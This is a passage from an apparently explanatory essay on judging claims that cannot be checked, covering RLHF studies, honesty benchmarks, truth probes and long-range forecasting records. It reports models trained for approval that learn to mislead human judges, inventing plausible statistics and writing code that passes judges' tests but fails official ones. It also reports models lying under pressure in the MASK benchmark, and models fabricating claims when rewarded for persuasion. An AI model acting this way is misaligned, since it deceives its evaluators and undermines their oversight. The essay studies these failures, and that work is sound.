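| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings of chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed. The last two columns give e₀. An evaluator who assumed that e₀ had stayed the same would have mistaken the rise in approval for a rise in accuracy.

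The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The untrained model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model invented plausible statistics and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but it was clearly laid out, so judges could easily find the mistake.

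Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that flaws in the set-up produced much of this effect. During training, the program cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it had no way to check whether answers were correct, and the model could not learn to give correct ones.

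When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model with a longer memory, asked it to reason step by step and supplied the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this only for the reading task with general ratings, and did not repeat the study with human judges. When they used the new model but cut the stories as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original study's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately shown only part of each story, because human judges in earlier work had not seen whole stories either.

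The criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training, where developers would normally supply the text that a question refers to. It matters less for unverifiable claims, such as those about the senator's private thoughts, because the model normally can't know the answer in those cases and the reward model can't check it.

### Judges who can't check

Later, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small Qwen models by rewarding them only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. On a test set named after London's Old Bailey criminal court, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. Training with a stubborn listener produced false information more often than training with a neutral one,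 so a more sceptical judge did not lead to more truthful arguments.

People behave similarly when they have to defend a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), false statements appeared in 51% of the conversations with model persuaders and 49% of those with human ones. Persuaders rarely relied only on statements that were misleading but technically true, which appeared without any false ones in just 1.4% of 3,563 conversations. In one analysis, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success. Even an unsubtle persuader can therefore manipulate a judge who relies on the tone of an answer.

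*NewsBench* (2026) found that domain experts often disagreed about whether claims in AI-written news were factual, so senior experts had to settle the labels. The model judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted, as model judges do in other factuality tests. But a fact-checker reviewed over 200 of these rejections and found that 60% were either correct or involved real ambiguity, so some of the judge's apparent errors were actually mistakes by the experts. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

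A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as by rejecting a false story about the senator because it misspells an aide's name. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore gives model judges a deliberately incomplete record and scores the reasons they give. Even a complete answer key doesn't remove the judge's opinions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) documents that a model's own knowledge can interfere when it should be grading against a supplied answer.

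One proposed aid is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, with judges who had strong prior beliefs. Model judges that imitated particular people's backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging an AI system they knew was usually right, and concluded that giving them useful help is not straightforward. Such experiments need claims whose answers the researchers know, even if the judges do not. Debate works best when one side can point to something the judge can confirm, which neither side could do for the burned village records.

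### Separating lies from errors

A test of honesty compares a model's statement with its belief, so it doesn't obviously require anyone to know the truth. Many published tests of "honesty" in fact measure accuracy, as Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, point out. A model that learns more facts then seems to become more honest. Their benchmark measures the two separately, using 1,500 examples. Each is built around a proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and the test has three steps:

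1. The model answers under pressure to say something false. It may, for instance, have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. This gives its statement, S.
2. The model answers neutral questions about the same proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions also answers two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they give its belief, B. If they don't, the benchmark records no belief.
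3. A model judge converts the answers into values of the proposition, and a program compares them. S ≠ B counts as a lie. B ≠ T, where T is the correct answer, counts as an error.

Suppose a model says in neutral conversations that the senator expected to lose, but says that the senator expected to win when it plays the senator's press secretary. The method would count the second statement as a lie whatever the senator thought. If the senator did expect to win, the method would be counting a true statement as a lie because it contradicts the model's mistaken belief.

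Among ten models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models are old, but the results show that honesty can fall as accuracy rises.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no consistent belief count the same as honest answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, although no model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases. At least 27 points of its score therefore came from those other cases. A developer could raise a model's score by training it to be vaguer.

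The measure of B is also a proxy. Ren and colleagues checked the whole process by hand on 150 examples and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them. When they asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth, its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time. Both checks support the method on ordinary lies, but neither would detect a model that gives the same false answer in every neutral conversation, because the benchmark would record that answer as the model's belief.

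*Telling FIBS* (2026) defines belief differently. It accepts several kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement, including good performance on training text that the model could predict well only by taking the statement as true. By this standard, a model that had learned a guidebook's false attendance figure would believe the figure and be honest in repeating it.

Ren and colleagues used only facts that people can verify and avoided widely debated ones. One could still compare S with B for the senator or the nuclear forecast, but many models might have no stable belief about them. In that case, how a test treats uncertainty matters a great deal. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had a model explore a text adventure and declare whether its quest was complete. A successful quest ended the game automatically, so every declaration of "complete"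 was false. When the only other choice was "unreachable", the model declared the quest complete in 22 of 40 games. With "incomplete" as a third choice, it did so in 7 of 40 and chose "incomplete" in 28.

In a separate comparison on matched games, one sentence explaining what counted as success reduced false declarations from 18 of 59 to none of 58. This was one model in one invented world, and the model may have chosen "incomplete" because that answer could never be wrong. Still, an evaluator who saw only the first version would have attributed the habit to the model, when it came partly from the list of permitted answers.

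### Contrast-consistent search

If a model's answers are unreliable evidence of its beliefs, an evaluator can use a probe to look for those beliefs in its internal activity. Most probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, called *contrast-consistent search*. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". Before training the probe, it subtracts the average activity for all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activity, and does the same for the "no" statements, so that the probe can't rely only on which word ends the statement.

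The probe then gives each version a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". The method looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two numbers add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second is small if at least one number is close to zero. Without the second term, a probe that always answered 0.5 would get a perfect total of 0. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the total is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the total is 0.25.

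A probe can get a perfect total under this formula without detecting truth. Suppose a probe detects whether a statement agrees with the newspapers, and the newspapers said that the senator expected to lose. The probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no", for a perfect total of zero, whatever the senator thought. Detecting any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has would also give a perfect total. So would reversing all of a perfect probe's answers, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

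The second term also rewards confidence on every question. If a model has no basis for an opinion about the village meeting, an accurate reading would be close to 0.5 for both versions, but the formula penalises that more than any other consistent answer.

### A third class for statements without a basis

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* identifies three assumptions behind this and similar probes, and argues that all three are wrong.

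- Many probes assume that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line, so a statement that is not clearly true must look false.
- They assume that people's labels match the model's knowledge. People can see on a map that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned anything about Bissau.
- They assume that the last word or punctuation mark in a sentence carries the signal.

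The paper's alternative, sAwMIL, sorts statements into *true*, *false* and *neither*. A statement belongs to the third class if the model's knowledge gives too little support to both the statement and its denial. To build the probe, the researchers:

1. treat each sentence as a bag of words or word parts, knowing the label of the sentence but not which part carries the signal;
2. find the most informative parts, using only those that complete the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia";
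3. train three separate detectors on these parts, one for each class, and convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

*Conformal prediction* then turns the result into a set of possible labels. If the researchers ask for 90% coverage, the set contains the dataset's label at least 90% of the time, as long as new statements resemble those used to set up the procedure. An uncertain statement may get the set "true or neither" instead of a single label.

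The researchers tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. Common probes did not transfer reliably between settings, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. The signals for truth and falsehood were not simple opposites, and the *neither* statements had a separate signal.

This is good evidence against forcing every statement into two classes, but it doesn't establish that the third signal marks a lack of grounds. The *neither* statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so the probe might be responding to unfamiliar words instead. "More than 40 people attended a village meeting in 1612" contains only familiar words, and a probe that had learned to detect unfamiliar names could still classify it as true or false. The new probe is also trained on labels that people assigned, so it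 only partly avoids the second problem the paper identifies.

### What a probe trained on checkable claims finds

For most statements that researchers use to train probes, the truth, the model's belief and common opinion coincide. A probe could follow any of the three and get nearly the same score. Researchers could tell which one it follows only by testing it on the unusual statements where the three differ.

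| Statement | Probe that reads truth | Probe that reads belief | Probe that reads common opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that everyone knows | True | True | True |
| A popular myth that the model rejects | False | False | True |
| A popular myth that the model accepts | False | True | True |

Researchers often leave out the last kind. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's *default belief* as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no reason to lie. The paper collects five answers to each question and drops the question if they disagree with the correct answer. This makes sense for testing whether a probe can detect the model's belief while the model plays a role, but it removes every case in which that belief differs from the truth.

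Some evidence suggests that probes detect more than patterns specific to one dataset. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on simple statements and found that, in capable models, they also worked on logically altered statements and short question-answering tasks. But the researchers caution that such probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, because models learn mostly by imitating human text.

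*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people in some past era believed with falsehoods that they did not. The direction in the model's activity that distinguishes the two kinds is almost at right angles to the direction of its truth probe. This is evidence that the probe doesn't simply register whether some group of people once believed a statement. The probe could still register what people accept today, and the researchers add that it may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

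A model's belief may not be a single thing either. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can encode a correct answer while giving a wrong one, and that another model's assertion in a conversation can shift the first model's internal signal for whether a claim is true. In the paper's own experiments on one Qwen model, a probe's reading changed with whichever answer the model kept. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that almost perfectly detected faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on the model they had trained for approval.

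A probe can't recover information that the model doesn't contain, whatever the probe tracks. If the fire erased every trace of the village attendance, no probe can recover that attendance. The senator's expectations may have left traces in the record, so a probe could recover a well-founded inference about them that the model hadn't stated. To learn whether that inference was correct, the evaluator would still need evidence of what the senator thought.

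## Inferring accuracy on uncheckable claims from checkable ones

Evaluators seldom rely on a proxy alone. They also look at how accurate a person or model has been on questions with known answers, and use that to decide how much to trust claims they can't check, such as those about the village meeting or the year 2100. Whether this is reasonable depends on how similar the two sets of claims are. A few studies have followed forecasters long enough to give some evidence on this.

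### The track-record argument

The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The source was accurate on the claims that evaluators could check.
2. The uncheckable claims resemble those claims in every respect that affects accuracy.
3. The source is therefore probably accurate on the uncheckable claims too.

An evaluator can establish the first premise by counting. The second is much harder to support, because claims do not become checkable at random. Forecasts with near deadlines resolve first, and less can change in a month than in 75 years. Historians can check a claim about the past if good records survive, but those records may also be in the model's training data. Fact-checkers choose claims of public interest, which many other people have also written about. The features that make a claim checkable may also make it easier to get right, which is the selection problem that affects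 calibration.

Checking more documented claims does not help an evaluator estimate a model's accuracy on undocumented ones. Suppose the evaluator thinks two cases are equally likely: the model is right about 90% of both documented and undocumented claims, or it is right about 90% of documented claims and only 60% of undocumented ones. The expected results on documented claims are the same in both cases, so the odds stay even and the expected accuracy on undocumented claims stays at 75%, whether the evaluator checks a hundred documented claims or a million. Only a test with different expected scores in the two cases can change that estimate.

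### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked the same people near-term and very long-term questions. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, many of them specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had described existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the approach as mostly asking people who had already shown good predictive accuracy for their honest impressions.

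By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

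However, individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. This weakens the track-record argument. A rule that always predicts no change would also predict no catastrophe by 2100, but nobody would trust that prediction just because the rule had predicted the price of hydrogen well. A person's good score on the same questions might also come from expecting little change.

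Progress in AI was the largest surprise. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the results AI systems reached on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they achieved gold-medal performance in July 2025.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
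| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought these outcomes unlikely, but the superforecasters were further off. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. An evaluator who could check only the AI questions would have preferred the experts, even though the superforecasters were closer on these climate questions.

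### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The two groups disagreed sharply about the long term. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, was 0.38%, while the experts' was 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between near-term accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-term risks it examined. If the more accurate forecasters had leaned clearly towards one group's median, their record would have been a reason to favour it.

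Near-term accuracy may still be a good guide to long-term accuracy despite this result. Nobody yet knows who is right about 2100, so the institute could compare near-term accuracy only with people's opinions about 2100. The test was also weak, because it used 38 questions and a correlation is hard to detect among people whose accuracy differs little.

The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but that makes them more credible on AI risk only if people who foresee higher benchmark scores are also better judges of whether AI could kill nearly everyone. Participants who doubted the danger often argued that killing people in remote places would be extremely difficult, and a result in mathematics has little bearing on that argument.

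Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not particularly extreme short-range ones. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. These participants may instead have expected the danger to come from systems that did not exist yet, so their near-term forecasts would look ordinary even if they were right about the danger. In either case, the near-term questions could not test the belief that set these participants apart.

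On questions about the years after 2030, the tournament also used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe and extinction. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters.

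If people who predict others well also predict events well, the superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores are a reason to prefer their lower estimates. But they earned those scores by predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may simply know what their colleagues think.

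Survival until 2100 would barely help settle the disagreement. A 0.38% chance of extinction implies a 99.62% chance of survival, and a 3% chance of extinction implies one of 97%. Survival would therefore shift the odds in favour of the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

### Forecasts made ten or more years ahead

Old forecasts can be hard to use as evidence even though their deadlines have passed. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasting exercises with horizons of at least ten years and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many predictions were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

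Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. A 1967 study predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 or over in 2000. The researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 or over. Most forecasters had not stated probabilities, so nobody could calculate a Brier score. There was also usually no simple forecast to compare with, so nobody could tell whether a forecaster had earned a good record by predicting only obvious things.

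*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids many of these problems because it uses numerical forecasts that Tetlock had collected decades earlier. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the declaration with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions and forecast changes to national borders. The last deadline passed in 2022.

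The table shows Brier scores. The base-rate forecast gives every country the share of cases in which a change really occurred.

| Subject and horizon | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
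| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Brier scores can rise at longer horizons even when forecasters are not losing skill. Few countries change within five years, so even the base-rate forecast scores well at that horizon. A fairer measure is how much of the base-rate forecast's error the forecasters removed. On nuclear weapons, the experts removed about two thirds of it at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, they removed about a third at 10 years but only an eighth at 25.

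The nuclear experts kept much of their skill in forecasts 25 years ahead. At that range, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Specialists on borders had no such advantage over other participants, so a good long-range record in one field of world politics did not guarantee a good record in another.

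Even the favourable result is limited, because Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. They describe the result as coming from easy questions in a calm period. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' success depends on three countries. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a discussion of the study, attributes the high scores to a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

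To project accuracy further ahead, Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores:

Brier score after t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)),

where α and β are positive numbers chosen to match the data. The curve starts at 0, rises with time and never exceeds 1. It suggests that the nuclear experts would still beat a constant 50% forecast after 100 years, while forecasts about borders would be no better than 50% soon after year 50. But the curve has only three horizons to fit and assumes that errors keep growing in the same way. A constant 50% is also easy to beat when change is rare. On the 25-year nuclear questions it would have scored 0.25, while forecasting no change anywhere scored 0.12.

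### A century-long forecast of nuclear war

The 1997 participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, a claim nearly the same as the one about a detonation before 2100.

| Years from 1997 | Nuclear experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No such attack occurred by 2022, so the experts have the better record so far. Their short-term and long-term forecasts are also more consistent with each other. If the risk in each decade is a constant f, the risk over T decades is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. The experts' 5% risk per decade gives 40% over a century, which matches their forecast, but the non-experts' 13% gives about 75%, well above their own forecast. An evaluator therefore has two reasons to trust the experts more, but doing so hardly changes the forecast for 2097 because the two groups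 almost agree on it.

The experts' better record also depends on a single outcome, the absence of a nuclear attack. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had happened between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Twenty-five years without an attack are weak evidence of low risk. With an annual risk of 5%, the chance of no attack in 25 years is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. With an annual risk of 1%, it is 78%, less than three times as high.

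Tetlock and colleagues nevertheless defend giving records some weight. They argue that to ignore records completely, an evaluator would have to be certain that some sudden break had made all past evidence useless. This is a fair reply to someone who says long-range forecasts are worthless, but an evaluator can't use it to determine how much weight a record deserves.

### Language models at different horizons

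Nobody can yet check a current language model's forecasts of events decades away, so the available tests cover much shorter periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* groups forecasts by how long before resolution the model made them. Both models and markets were generally less accurate when forecasting further from resolution. Some models beat the market at those longer ranges, but the market became more accurate than they were close to resolution because it incorporated breaking news faster.

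A model's forecasts can therefore become less accurate the further ahead they look, while still improving relative to its competitors' forecasts. An evaluator judging whether a forecast for 2100 is accurate needs the absolute error as well as the comparison, because a forecast can beat a poor market forecast and still be poor.

Human forecasters' accuracy can decline slowly as they forecast up to a year or so ahead. Open Philanthropy describes unpublished results from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance at telling which events would happen. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Assuming the same stability over 75 years would still be a guess.

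### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also test long-range predictions by training a model only on text written before a chosen date, then testing it on later events whose outcomes are already known. Unlike a backtest of a modern model, this does not depend on asking the model to ignore later information in its training data.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. The researchers measured how surprising short descriptions of later events were to the model. Surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, according to their account as quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. When the model was asked about the future directly, its answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world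 war and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They used descriptions of 2,344 historical events and calculated

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text) / length of the text in bytes.

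A 50-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ has a surprise of 2 bits per byte. For models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around their training cutoff and reached a higher level after it. For a modern Llama model, which had probably read about all the events, surprise stayed almost flat.

These results show that the models know less about the years after their cutoffs, but they do not measure forecasting accuracy, because the test includes only events that happened. To test whether a model with a 1913 cutoff could predict a war, an evaluator would have to compare the probabilities it gives to war and to continued peace. Unfamiliar language can also raise a model's surprise. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern common-sense test in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern Qwen model's fell from 66% to 54%.

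The models are also often wrong about events before their cutoffs. The best version of TypewriterLM gave both the right year and correct details only 6.2% of the time, and the best version of Talkie did so 34.5% of the time. If such a model fails to predict an event in 1950, the reason may be its limited ability rather than the difficulty of predicting 20 years ahead.

Some later knowledge also leaks in. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series of volumes that began before 1913 and continued for decades, which the filter had dated by its first volume. Measured leakage was below 1%, but they caution that they could have missed subtler kinds, such as modern social values. They name retrospective forecasting as a direction for future work, and Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasts worsen with distance. Until that work is done,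 these models offer a promising way to test the second premise but almost no evidence for it.

### Evidence that would justify the inference

Accuracy that holds steady as the horizon lengthens would count in a source's favour, provided that the questions stay comparable and the evaluator allows for changing base rates. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a model will be right about 85% of ten-year claims, and another predicts 65%. If the model gets 34 of 40 such claims right, the odds shift towards the first hypothesis by a factor of

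(0.85/0.65)³⁴ × (0.15/0.35)⁶ ≈ 57.

This is strong evidence about ten-year claims, but it is weaker if one event, such as an election, decided many of them. It supports a forecast for 2100 only to the extent that nothing important changes between year 10 and year 75.

Evaluators can also record claims now and check them later. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, which will show whether people who were accurate about 2024 are also accurate eight years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues recommend that people who disagree about long-range forecasting state beforehand what they expect such tests to find. In their example, sceptics see a 10% chance that experts will have a specified advantage beyond 25 years, and optimists see a 50% chance. If the advantage appears, the odds that the optimists are right rise fivefold, and the sceptics can't explain the result away afterwards.

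Claims about the past can be checked later against an archive that nobody has read yet. Suppose unread attendance lists survive for 120 villages, and the lists for another 80 have burned. An evaluator records a model's estimates for all 200 villages and then has someone read the surviving lists. The model can't have memorised them, so a good result would be evidence that it can infer attendance from other facts. Extending that result to the other 80 villages is reasonable if the fires had nothing to do with attendance or with how much other evidence survives. It is less reasonable if the surviving lists come mainly from large, rich villages that kept them in stone buildings.

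Knowing why a source is accurate also helps. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce the experts' nuclear forecasts, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it sees a threat to its existence. Those questions bear directly on who will build a bomb next, but less on whether anyone will use one. In the 1997 data, people's forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons barely correlated with their forecasts of nuclear war.

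For the senator, an evaluator could test the model on politicians whose private diaries are due to be opened, although politicians who keep candid diaries may differ from those who don't. For the mask mandate, the closest test is to have the model predict the results of randomised trials of masks before they are published. Success would support the model's judgement about masks, but a trial in a few hundred villages or clinics doesn't measure many of the effects a national order would have had in April 2020, or how many people would have obeyed it.
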